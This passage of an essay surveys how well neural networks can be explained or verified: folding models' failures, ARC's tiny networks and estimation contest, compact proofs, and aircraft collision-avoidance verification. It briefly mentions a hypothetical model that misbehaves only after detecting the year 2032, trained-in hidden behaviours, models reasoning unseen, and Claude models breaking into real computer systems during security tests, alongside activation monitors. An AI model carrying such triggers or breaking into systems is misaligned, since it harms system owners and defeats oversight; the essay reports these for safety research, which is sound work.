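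By the late blocks, the pair table roughly encodes the distances between residues. A linear function of a pair's numbers accounts for about 90% of the variation in the final distance between the two residues. When the team shifted the numbers to represent distances closer to 5.5 ångströms, a typical gap between facing strands, hairpins formed again.

This is good evidence about mechanism, because the team changed a particular signal and got the change in shape that their account implied. But it covers only hairpins and helices within stretches of 12 to 25 residues, and contacts between distant parts of a protein may work differently. About 60% of the full swaps failed, and the two-stage account gives no way to predict which ones will fail. The altered structures also had low confidence scores, and the team could not find real sequences that would fold into them.

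None of these experiments used AlphaFold itself. Pair tables from OpenFold and Boltz-1 still worked in ESMFold after a linear conversion, which is some reason to expect the findings to carry over to AlphaFold. At the best block, pair tables from ESMFold itself succeeded about 22% of the time, compared with 15% for OpenFold and 10% for Boltz-1.

### Thousands of named features

In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to cover much more of ESMFold at once. They trained sparse autoencoders at five depths of the model. These small networks rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that a person can name each feature. A language model named 8,567 features based on where each was most active. Some features stand for a single kind of residue, others for a relation such as two strands pairing up.

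They then traced which earlier features drive later ones. Known biochemistry supports about 73% of these links. For example, leucine is linked to long-range contacts, and it tends to sit in a protein's buried core, where distant parts of the chain meet. One unsupported link runs from glycine and histidine to disulfide bonds, which only cysteine forms. A mismatch like this might come from a bad shortcut in ESMFold or from a mistake in the labels or the tracing, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between these causes. When the team switched off an earlier feature, the linked later feature changed 1.42 times as much as under a closely matched control, so the links are real on average, but many are weak.

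Narrow scope probably helped both studies. Chemists already knew that charge and distance matter in folding, so Lu and colleagues knew what to look for, and Liu and colleagues had established facts to check their links against. Someone studying a general chatbot has no comparable set of facts. Even so, it took researchers years after AlphaFold 2's release to explain just part of the process.

Neither study lets a user predict when a model will be wrong. Liu and colleagues tested something close to this by using their features to estimate ESMFold's confidence and its true accuracy at each residue. The features accounted for 84% of the variation in confidence but only 60% of the variation in accuracy. Confidence already correlates fairly closely with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.72), so the features may add little warning beyond the confidence score.

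The features did worse on mutations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, changes in the features scored about 0.75 at separating harmful mutations from harmless ones. An existing, less interpretable method, which uses only the probability a language model assigns to the mutated sequence, scored 0.887.

### Proteins with two shapes

Some proteins switch between two stable folds, both of which matter to their function. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) tested prediction methods on 92 of these proteins. A method succeeded on a protein if its predictions included both measured folds.

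| Method | Proteins with both folds found, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, standard settings | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2, version for protein complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 7 |
| AlphaFold 2 with parts of the alignment masked | 7 |
| AlphaFold 2 run on clusters of similar sequences | 18 |
| All methods together | 32 |

The combined figure took over 280,000 predictions, and most of these structures were probably in the training data. For seven proteins whose second fold was not in the training data, about 280,000 more predictions found the second fold of only one. Seven is a small sample, and one case is doubtful because the protein may take the predicted shape when it is not bound to its partner.

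The evidence for memorisation is more informative than the success rates. One end of the bacterial protein RfaH forms helices when attached to the rest of the protein, but folds into strands on its own. Chakravarty and colleagues gave a version of AlphaFold 2 the sequence of that end, without related sequences or recycling. All 25 predictions had helices, which is wrong for the isolated piece but matches a structure probably in the training data. Since the network had no related sequences to use, it must have got the helices from an association stored in its weights.

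Better sampling may help with some of these proteins. Chakravarty and colleagues mention a later method that found the missing fold of one of the seven. But according to a January 2026 review, *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, current models still tend to predict one dominant shape.

### Pockets that should no longer bind

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar models respond to the chemistry of a binding site. They started with CDK2, a human protein that holds the small molecule ATP in a pocket, and changed all 11 residues that touch the ATP. They also simulated the physics of each altered pocket to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

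| Change to the pocket | ATP bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All found the pocket |
| All 11 became glycine, the smallest residue | 42% | All kept ATP in place |
| All 11 became phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | Two kept ATP inside, two shifted it |
| Each became a residue with very different properties | 0% | All kept ATP in the original site |

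The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation suggests that ATP would often still bind there. But in the last two rows, the models put the molecule where it could not physically fit, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. The team got similar results with MEK1, a protein none of the models had seen in training, although one of the four models could not place the molecule correctly even in the unaltered pocket.

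They then made the same three changes in 285 other protein complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on each. When it had placed the molecule correctly before the changes, it left the molecule in the same place more than half the time. Masters and colleagues suggest this is because a search for related sequences and known structures probably returns the same results for the altered protein as for the original, so much of the model's input doesn't change.

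This result is compatible with the finding that folding models use charge if charge is one influence among several. The two seem to conflict because the original pocket holds ATP partly through positively charged residues, which the changes removed. Lu and colleagues showed that changing the charge signal can change a hairpin, but they did not show how much that signal matters relative to everything else the network has learned. Someone would need to know that too to predict the failures in CDK2.

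Masters and colleagues also looked for what distinguished the complexes that fooled AlphaFold 3 from the rest of the 285. They checked the protein's family, the number of similar training examples and several physical properties of the pocket and the molecule, but none of these separated the two groups.

Nobody designing a drug would change 11 residues at once, but single mutations do occur in patients and viruses. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) finds that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 have limited accuracy in predicting how a single mutation deforms a protein, particularly when the effect is large.

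### Structure where there is none

Many proteins have disordered regions, which never settle into one shape. AlphaFold 2 usually represents these as long, loose loops that a biologist can easily recognise. AlphaFold 3's diffusion model sometimes produces a compact fold instead. Its developers made this less common by training AlphaFold 3 partly on predictions from an earlier model that produced the loops, but they did not eliminate it.

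In *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, Gopalan and Narayanan (2025) compared AlphaFold 3's predictions for 72 proteins with DisProt, a database of disordered regions. The predictions disagreed with DisProt on 32% of residues. Gopalan and Narayanan count 22% of residues as hallucinations, where AlphaFold 3 predicted order in a disordered region or the reverse, and attribute the other 10% to context. They chose proteins known to have disordered regions, so the rate for proteins in general should be lower.

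### The confidence score

Users can't inspect AlphaFold's reasons for a shape, so they rely on the score that comes with it. The score estimates a measure of accuracy called LDDT. To compute LDDT for a residue, take the distances to its neighbours in the true structure and find $f(\delta)$, the share of them that the prediction reproduces to within $\delta$ ångströms. Then average over four tolerances:

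$$\text{LDDT} = \frac{f(0.5) + f(1) + f(2) + f(4)}{4} .$$

If every distance is off by 1.5 ångströms, the prediction fails the two strict tolerances and passes the two loose ones, so the LDDT is 0.5, or 50 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

Because the true structure is unknown when someone needs a prediction, AlphaFold 2 also learns during training to estimate each residue's LDDT from its internal numbers for that residue, as *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains. Users see this estimate as a score called pLDDT. By convention, 90 or more means very high confidence, 70 to 90 high, 50 to 70 low, and below 50 very low. The score covers only a residue's surroundings, and a separate estimate covers how the larger parts of a protein are positioned relative to each other.

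The score works well on ordinary proteins. Chakravarty and colleagues accept that AlphaFold 2 scores predictions of single shapes very reliably. AlphaFold 3's developers checked that low scores pick out disordered regions in proteins kept out of its training. False structure in those regions often scores far below 50, according to the 2025 review *AlphaFold 3*, so a careful user gets a warning.

The confidence score is much less useful for the failures described above. For the fold-switching proteins, about 30% of the predictions from the most successful method matched neither measured fold, and that share rose to nearly 70% among its highest-scoring predictions. In the test on 285 complexes, AlphaFold 3 left the molecule in place in 42% to 52% of the cases with confidence above 80, depending on how the team had altered the pocket.

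Sarti and Cazals (2026), in *Fold or flop*, looked for such cases across AlphaFold 2's predictions for human proteins. Their separate score, based on how tightly residues pack together, penalizes oddities such as very long, bent helices. In 15.8% of 23,393 predictions, at least a tenth of all residues had high AlphaFold confidence but looked implausible on the packing score. This figure measures disagreement between the two scores, and Sarti and Cazals say the labels behind their score are imperfect, so the true error rate could be quite different. Standard software for checking protein structures also missed the implausible shapes, because a bent helix can look normal at each residue.

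Rathkopf nevertheless defends relying on AlphaFold, arguing that scientists draw conclusions from a whole workflow, which can be reliable even though the model at its centre is opaque and sometimes produces false structure. The confidence score works as an error detector because it is trained for a different goal than the part of the model that generates shapes. People can build such a workflow only where they already know a lot about the subject, so knowledge of proteins partly makes up for ignorance about the network.

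I think this is right about the hand-written parts of the workflow but gives the score too much credit. The penalty for overlapping chains is based on a fact about atoms that holds for every protein, and is much like the rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. (As Rathkopf describes it, the penalty covers overlaps between chains, which would not include ATP in a pocket.) The score, like the shape, is a product of training, and both are computed from the same internal numbers. If those numbers encode a memorised fold, both can easily be wrong.

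How often this matters depends on how people choose their inputs. King points out that nature, unlike an opponent, does not try to deceive scientists, so someone studying natural proteins meets AlphaFold's blind spots only by chance. Protein designers, however, may generate thousands of new sequences and keep the ones that a folding model scores highest. This search favours sequences whose scores are too high, so it can unintentionally work like KataGo's attacker. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) warns against ranking designs this way, citing mutations that reversed the charges around ATP without substantially lowering the model's confidence.

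### How a wrong structure could reach a patient

Suppose AlphaFold 3 predicts with high confidence that a candidate drug binds in a pocket where it cannot. Chemists make the compound and test whether it binds the real protein. If it doesn't, the project has lost some weeks and money. If it binds anyway, biologists test it on cells and then in animals, where they also check for toxic effects. Doctors give it to people only after these tests, starting with a few volunteers at low doses and moving on to larger groups of patients, whom they compare with others receiving a different treatment or a placebo. Regulators review the results before anyone can sell the drug.

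The expected cost of one wrong structure is therefore roughly

$$s = c + mH ,$$

where $c$ is the cost of the wasted work, $m$ is the chance that every later check misses the problem, and $H$ is the harm to patients if it gets through. If three checks each missed one bad compound in ten, and did so independently, $m$ would be one in a thousand. Independence is easier to believe here than between AlphaFold's structure and its confidence score, because a binding test measures the actual molecule and owes nothing to AlphaFold's training.

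As with KataGo, severity here depends on what people do with the output, since neither $m$ nor $H$ depends on AlphaFold's scope. Whether the checks reduce severity or failure rate depends partly on where we draw the system's boundary. If we consider AlphaFold alone, a failure is a wrong structure, and the checks reduce severity because they ensure that wrong structures do little harm. If we consider the whole process of drug development, the checks reduce the failure rate, since a failure is then a harmful drug and the checks make those rare.

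These checks test the compound, not the predicted structure behind it. A drug can work even if that structure was wrong, and nobody may ever find out. The checks also cover only compounds that chemists make. If AlphaFold wrongly suggests that a useful compound won't bind, chemists may never make it, and nobody will know that patients are missing a useful drug.

Masters and colleagues recommend cheaper checks before laboratory testing. Researchers can count overlapping atoms, which takes almost no time and would have exposed some of the impossible ATP predictions. They can also repeat the prediction with different random starting points and simulate the physics of the predicted structure.

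Prediction errors can reach patients by other routes that have fewer checks. If a genetics clinic used a predicted structure to decide whether a patient's mutation was harmless, an error could affect treatment without any laboratory test to catch it. These models also handle single mutations poorly, so errors would be both more likely and more serious.

Narrow biological models can also be misused, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that insight into how they work could speed up harmful protein engineering.

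Automation could shorten the route further. King describes "self-driving laboratories", in which software chooses experiments, robots carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose what to try next. King warns that connecting AI systems to laboratories in this way could automate error and link scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. In such a laboratory, a folding model's connected authority would include whatever the robots could make without a person's approval.

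## Very small networks: what a full explanation costs and what it proves

Researchers have explained parts of the folding models, but nobody can yet use those parts to predict when the models will be wrong. The models' size seems an obvious reason. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, has instead worked on trained networks so small that all their weights, or parameters, would fit on a few pages. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released a collection of these networks, each with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters, but they could not fully explain one with 432 despite putting a lot of work into it.

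The tasks are extremely narrow. In the family ARC has studied longest, a network reads a short list of numbers, one at a time, and outputs the position of the second-largest.

### Ten parameters, fully explained

The smallest network that ARC works through has ten parameters and takes two numbers as input, so the second-largest is the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons, whose values change as the numbers arrive. If the arithmetic gives a negative value, the neuron holds zero instead.

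ARC's researchers also built a perfect version by hand, which is the easiest way to see how the trained one works. Call the two numbers $x_0$ and $x_1$. Once both have arrived, the hand-built neurons hold

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_0), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_0 - x_1).$$

The score for the first position is $h_1 - h_2$, which always equals $x_1 - x_0$. The score for the second position is $x_0 - x_1$, and the network picks the position with the higher score. For the inputs 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

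The trained network does almost the same thing. Its score for the second position minus its score for the first is

$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1 ,$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive. Their values depend on which of six wedges the input falls in, if we plot $x_0$ against $x_1$ and let the wedges meet at the origin. Four wedges lie entirely on one side of the line $x_0 = x_1$, and there it is enough to check which coefficient is larger to prove that the network is always right. The line itself runs through the other two. Exact subtraction would need $a_0 = a_1$ in those two wedges, but in the trained network the coefficients differ by about one part in $2^{11} = 2{,}048$.

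All the errors come from that small difference. It tilts the network's dividing line away from the true one by about half of 1/2,048 of a radian, and inputs in the thin gap between the lines get the wrong answer. There is a gap at both ends of the line. ARC's test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the gaps' share of a full circle:

$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2048}}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{2\pi \times 2048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000} .$$

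This is very close to the rate ARC's researchers measured by running the network. The calculation took a handful of operations, while measuring such a rare error takes tens of thousands of runs. The calculation also shows that the network can only go wrong when the two numbers are within about one part in 2,000 of each other. Anyone planning to use the network on near-ties would know about the problem before the first failure, whereas nobody could have known in advance about KataGo's problem with rings.

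### How ARC tests an explanation

ARC treats an explanation of a network as a "mechanistic estimate" of its performance, which is a figure deduced from the weights instead of measured on examples. Under this definition, a convincing account of what each neuron does counts only if it helps to work out how often the network is right.

For practical purposes, ARC compares the estimate's error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat. The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time, and running it on 10,000 random lists would typically estimate that figure to within about 0.2 percentage points. This takes roughly 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. A mechanistic method has to be at least as accurate with the same amount of computation. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC averages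 the error over many slightly altered copies of the network.

ARC uses a stricter test, called surprise accounting, to decide whether an understanding is *full*. The test adds up the coincidences an explanation relies on, measured in bits, where one bit is a coincidence as likely as a coin landing heads. For the ten-parameter network, the signs of the parameters and the sizes of four of them account for 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in the four easy wedges adds 4 bits, and the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two wedges adds 22, for a total of about 40.

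ARC compares this total with the selection that training did, measured in the same units. If an explanation relies on far more coincidence than training could have produced, some of that coincidence has a reason that the explanation leaves out. Forty bits is plausibly the amount of selection that training had to do here, mostly to make those coefficients nearly equal, so ARC's researchers are fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

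### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network finds the second-largest of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking it piece by piece, as with the wedges, would already take too many checks to count as a good explanation. ARC's researchers shortened the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights, so that one check could cover several. Their estimate roughly matched sampling, though they are less sure that it meets the stricter test. They learned enough to build a network by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

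This network has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, and it reads ten numbers. Checking it piece by piece is infeasible because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the researchers looked for neurons with recognisable functions. One neuron holds the largest number before the latest one. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Three more combine such quantities, and two of these use the maximum of the list with one recent number left out. This maximum is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

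The researchers built a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten of these "leave-one-out" maxima, and it was right 99% of the time. But that explains only the network they built. In the trained network, they had decoded five of the 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 are densely connected to the rest and don't clearly match anything in the hand-built version. Even the five formulas are approximate, and nobody had worked out how their errors add up. This knowledge therefore did not yield an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy, let alone a description of the lists on which it fails.

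All three networks do the same job, on lists of two, three and ten numbers respectively. They accept no other input and can output only a position in the list. This narrow scope probably made the 432-parameter network easier to understand, as it did with the folding models, but it wasn't enough. ARC's researchers could not fully explain the network, even though it is tiny by any practical standard.

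### Estimates for networks that have learned nothing

ARC is interested in this problem because a model's failures can be too rare for testing to find. ARC's *Competing with sampling* discusses one starting point for a safety plan, which is to build a detector that scores a model's outputs for catastrophe and then train the model to keep its average score low. Estimating that average by trying random inputs is extremely slow if catastrophes are rare. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random testing could easily miss this trigger, even though it must be somewhere in the weights.

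ARC has since made progress on an easier version of the problem. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents a method for estimating an untrained network's average output over random inputs. The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers, and its weights are still random. The method starts with the statistical distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it, without running the network.

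For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute. In some cases, it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the code. It did even better on rare events. Using as much arithmetic as $N$ sample runs, it sometimes estimated probabilities of $1/(100N)$ to within 30%.

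Suppose an engineer can do at most 10,000 runs. If all of them are clean, the $3/n$ rule supports a failure rate of no more than 3 in 10,000. A method this good could estimate the rate of a failure that happens once in a million uses.

But an untrained network does nothing useful, and ARC's method depends on the randomness. It assumes that the values inside the network follow a bell curve, then corrects for small departures from it. Training can create large, specific departures, which may be what a safety engineer most needs to know about. ARC's researchers hope to handle these with "advice", extra information about which departures to track, updated at each step of training. They expect this to be much harder than their work so far.

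ARC's methods also break down as networks get deeper, even when the networks are untrained, so in 2026 it launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with the competition platform AIcrowd. The warm-up round used random networks with eight hidden layers, and ARC promised in its announcement at least $100,000 in prizes for later rounds. The next round, announced in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, had deeper networks and larger prizes.

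One contest entry shows how hard it is to beat sampling with understanding. The method in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) scored 4.2 times better than plain random sampling on 50 test networks. It runs every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs, so it improves the sampling without using anything about how a particular network works. The contest allows this, but ARC sets aside $10,000 and $20,000 in the two main phases for methods that improve understanding, with a preference for mechanistic ones (*Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*). ARC still strongly expects the best possible method to be mechanistic, though it acknowledged when it announced the contest that good estimates are hard to get for *trained* networks, even tiny ones.

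### Turning a mechanism into a guarantee

Unlike an estimate, a proof guarantees an upper limit on the failure rate. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which ARC funded, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to derive such proofs from explanations of how networks work. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

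A transformer gives each item in its input a share of its attention and combines the items in proportion to those shares. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower whole number, so 50 gets about 480 times as much as 45. The network then copies the number that gets the most attention into its output. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on order left accuracy almost unchanged.

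There are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, so a computer can check all of them without any understanding of how the network works. Gross and colleagues compared this with 101 ways of proving a minimum accuracy that take less computation, most of which relied on what they had learned about the mechanism. The table shows results for some of them, averaged over the 151 networks.

| What the proof relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
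|---|---|---|
| Checking every input | $2^{47}$ (141 trillion) | 0.9992 |
| The network's separate parts, and the small effect of order | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 0.953 |
| Also the attention paid to larger numbers | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 0.702 |
| The same, without a trick for combining parts | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 |
| The same as 0.702, but with one part simplified and its leftover bounded by a standard method | $2^{21}$ | 0.000003 |

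The 0.953 proof takes about four million times less computation than checking every input, because it only checks inputs with at most three different numbers. To cover the list 12, 7, 40, 25, for example, it checks lists such as 12, 12, 40, 25 and 7, 7, 40, 25. A smaller number misleads the network most when it fills all the spare places, which here are the first two. If the network is right on these lists, it must also be right on the original.

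The 0.702 proof saves more work by grouping inputs. The network gives small numbers little attention, so the proof doesn't handle each of them separately. It assumes that every sufficiently small number in a group is as misleading as the worst of them. If the network might be wrong under that assumption, the whole group counts as wrong.

Each guarantee also puts an upper limit on the failure rate, which is really about 0.08%. The 0.953 proof gives a limit of 4.7%, about 60 times the real rate, and the 0.702 proof gives a limit of 30%. Ordinary testing gives a tighter limit than either proof, since 100 random inputs without an error would support a limit of 3% at 95% confidence.

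One advantage of the proofs over testing is that they identify particular inputs on which the network is right. The network stays right on those inputs however often each one turns up. Even a clever opponent limited to those inputs could not make it fail, whereas KataGo's good record depended on opponents who didn't look for rings.

Narrow scope matters here independently of explanation. The method that treats the network as a black box gave the best guarantee in the table, and it was possible only because the set of inputs is finite and small. Four numbers was the longest input for which Gross and colleagues could feasibly check every case. With ten numbers, there would be $64^{10}$ possible inputs, more than a billion billion.

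### Why the guarantees are so loose

A proof has to cover the worst case for anything it doesn't explain. Suppose 100 small unexplained terms, each worth plus or minus 1, add up inside a network. If their signs are random, the total will typically be about 10 in size, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs must allow for 100. If 100 such totals then combine in the next layer, the result is typically around 100, but the worst case is 10,000. The gap between the typical result and the worst case grows with every layer.

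Gross and colleagues ran into this with the attention rule. In the finished table of attention scores, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so ignoring the rest adds little error. But computing that table means multiplying several matrices, which they wanted to avoid. They instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftovers combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

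Some of the looseness is easier to repair. If two parts of the network depend on the same number, a crude proof may treat that number as 10 in one part and 50 in the other, which is impossible. Avoiding most of this error raised the guarantee from 0.349 to 0.702. The researchers could do this because they knew that some parts of the network barely change as certain inputs vary. Guarantees were also tighter for networks that followed the simple attention pattern more closely, even when the proofs were equally long.

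Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, partly, they say, because they don't understand how the network copies 64 numbers through a space with only 32 dimensions. They also suspect that many networks have no short, readable reason why the leftover errors don't build up. The errors may cancel just because they are unrelated to each other, in which case a better explanation would not help because there would be nothing more to explain.

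This has a blunt consequence for failure rates. Suppose that an explanation proves a network right on a share $c$ of its inputs, as they occur in use. The only guarantee it gives is

$$p \le 1 - c .$$

To show that a system fails less than once in a billion uses, an explanation must leave less than one use in a billion unexplained. Explaining 95% of what a network does may be a fine scientific achievement, but it only shows that the failure rate is at most 5%. A partial explanation can't rule out failures in the part it leaves out. It can still predict particular failures, as the superko finding did for KataGo, and engineers can fix those.

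One way out is to give up on certainty. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with the typical case, and ARC's estimates do roughly this by treating whatever remains unexplained as random until there is a reason not to. This makes the numbers much more useful, but the assumption will be wrong wherever the unexplained part contains a pattern, such as a dangerous trigger like Hilton's 2032.

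### Clock arithmetic and shuffles

Later proofs covered slightly harder networks. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. These transformers contain a layer of neurons that earlier explanations had treated as a black box. The researchers found that each neuron in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the rectangles together approximate the whole area. Mathematicians know how large the error of such an approximation can be, so the researchers could bound the layer's error without running every input through every neuron.

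The other follow-up began with a disagreement between two research teams. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations, such as rotations or shuffles, that meets a few conditions, including that doing one operation after another always gives another operation in the set. Networks can learn to predict the result of combining two operations. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), each team published an explanation of how networks do this. Both explanations looked valid, but they contradict each other.

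Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to examine the dispute. The two earlier explanations had convinced their discoverers, but both were too incomplete to give a useful guarantee of accuracy. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then found further structure in the networks and wrote a fuller explanation. For networks that combine shuffles of five objects, it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy in only 45% of those they trained, using about a third of the computation needed to check every input.

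Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many popular methods for explaining networks produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparent brain activity out of the standard analysis. An explanation that has to produce a correct number is much harder to get by accident, which is a good reason to want a test like ARC's or a proof like those above. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider compact proofs a promising approach, though Jaburi has worked on them.

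### How far explanation can go

The strongest recent case for optimism comes from much larger models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of neuron responses serve one main function and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks that most of the seemingly unrelated responses within a neuron grew from a single idea, whereas researchers had long believed that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron to save space. One neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up also responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If this is right, explaining each neuron makes its neighbours easier to explain, and large networks might even be easier to understand than small ones.

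The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls this important work but rejects the more excited reactions to it, partly because the figures of 1.7% of neurons in 2023 and 90% now are not directly comparable. AlgZoo suggests another reason for caution. ARC's researchers could describe five neurons of the 432-parameter network with formulas, which are far more exact than any English label, but they still could not work out the network's accuracy. Small, unexplained terms also made the proofs on the four-number networks much weaker.

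Labelled neurons can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that individual neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into a model.

Neel Nanda used to think that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and no longer does. Nanda's main concern is superintelligent AI, but several of the reasons apply to any large network:

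- Current tools miss things, and there is no independent record of what a network is really doing to check an explanation against.
- Alongside some clean structure, networks seem to have a long tail of messy special cases and half-learned habits.
- Finding a dangerous mechanism shows that it exists, but failing to find one proves little. Nobody knows whether it would be enough to understand 90% of a model, or 99%, or 99.99%.

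The last point is another form of the $1 - c$ problem. Nanda concludes that interpretability should be one of several layers of defence, and that it helps as long as it catches some failures the other layers miss. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that the team has judged its methods by tasks with measurable results since turning to more immediate problems.

Nanda is less sure about what large numbers of AI systems doing research might achieve, and their work seems the most likely way for the pessimists to be proved wrong. Explaining the 11 unexplained neurons in ARC's network may take more patience than insight, and ARC already encourages contestants to use language models. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'", because it wants an algorithm that turns weights into estimates, whether or not a person could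 follow the reasoning. If that worked, engineers could have a sound limit on a network's failure rate and still be unable to explain how the network works.

Lindsey gives several reasons why Anthropic's interpretability team turned to nearer-term work. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's newest models, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less than it used to. Claude models had also broken into real computer systems during security tests, and investigators needed to know why. A partial explanation can be enough to answer questions like these, which concern one model on one occasion.

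The team has also built monitors that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses them in production but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. Such a monitor can lower the failure rate even if no one can fully explain the model. But someone still has to find out how often it misses a problem, and for now the only way is to test it.

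## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks: verified without being explained

The proofs about small transformers began with an explanation of how the transformers work. Engineers can also prove properties of a network that nobody can explain, provided it has few inputs and they can state exactly what it must do. The best-studied example is a set of 45 small networks that produce turning advice to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. They have far fewer possible outputs than KataGo, but a mistake could make two aircraft collide.

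### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X. When another aircraft (the intruder) is nearby, the system gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right.

The system's designers used a computer to calculate a score for each of five pieces of advice in each situation. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the resulting table. Seven quantities define a situation: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The table covers 120 million situations, so it holds 600 million scores.

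Even that thinned-out version takes up over 2 gigabytes, which is too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian and colleagues tried decision trees, but trees of up to 100 megabytes changed the advice in more than 6% of situations. A neural network trained to imitate the table needed only 2.4 megabytes. The best two scores are often close, so a small error can swap them. The team therefore penalised errors more heavily if they pushed the scores towards a swap. The network then matched 90–94% of the table's turning advice, up from 72–74%. In simulated encounters, it did better than the table on most measures, because it smooths out the jumps between the table's entries.

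Engineers later replaced this network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until loss of separation (nine values). Each network has five inputs, 300 hidden units in six layers, and about 13,000 parameters. It outputs a score for each of the five options, and the system advises the one with the lowest score.

Nobody can tell from the weights why a network advises a left turn. Engineers know what it should advise at each of the table's 120 million points, and a computer could check them all, but real sensor readings fall between the points. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none of those had ended in failure, the $3/n$ rule would only support the claim that the failure rate is at most about two per million encounters.

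The networks are a prototype. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the system's logic as large tables and proposes shrinking them into diagrams of yes-or-no questions instead.

### How a verifier searches

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, in which case the unit is "on". Otherwise the unit outputs zero. Once we fix which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula. A verifier searches these linear pieces for an input that breaks a stated rule. If no piece contains one, the rule holds for every input in the range.

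Take a network with one input $x$, between −2 and 3, and two hidden units:

$$a = \max(0,\,x), \qquad b = \max(0,\,x-1), \qquad y = a - 2b .$$

Suppose we want to prove that the output $y$ is never above 1. There are four combinations to check:

| $a$ | $b$ | Inputs where this happens | Formula for $y$ | Range of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −2 to 0 | $0$ | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | $x$ | 0 to 1 |
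| On | On | 1 to 3 | $2 - x$ | −1 to 1 |
| Off | On | None | – | – |

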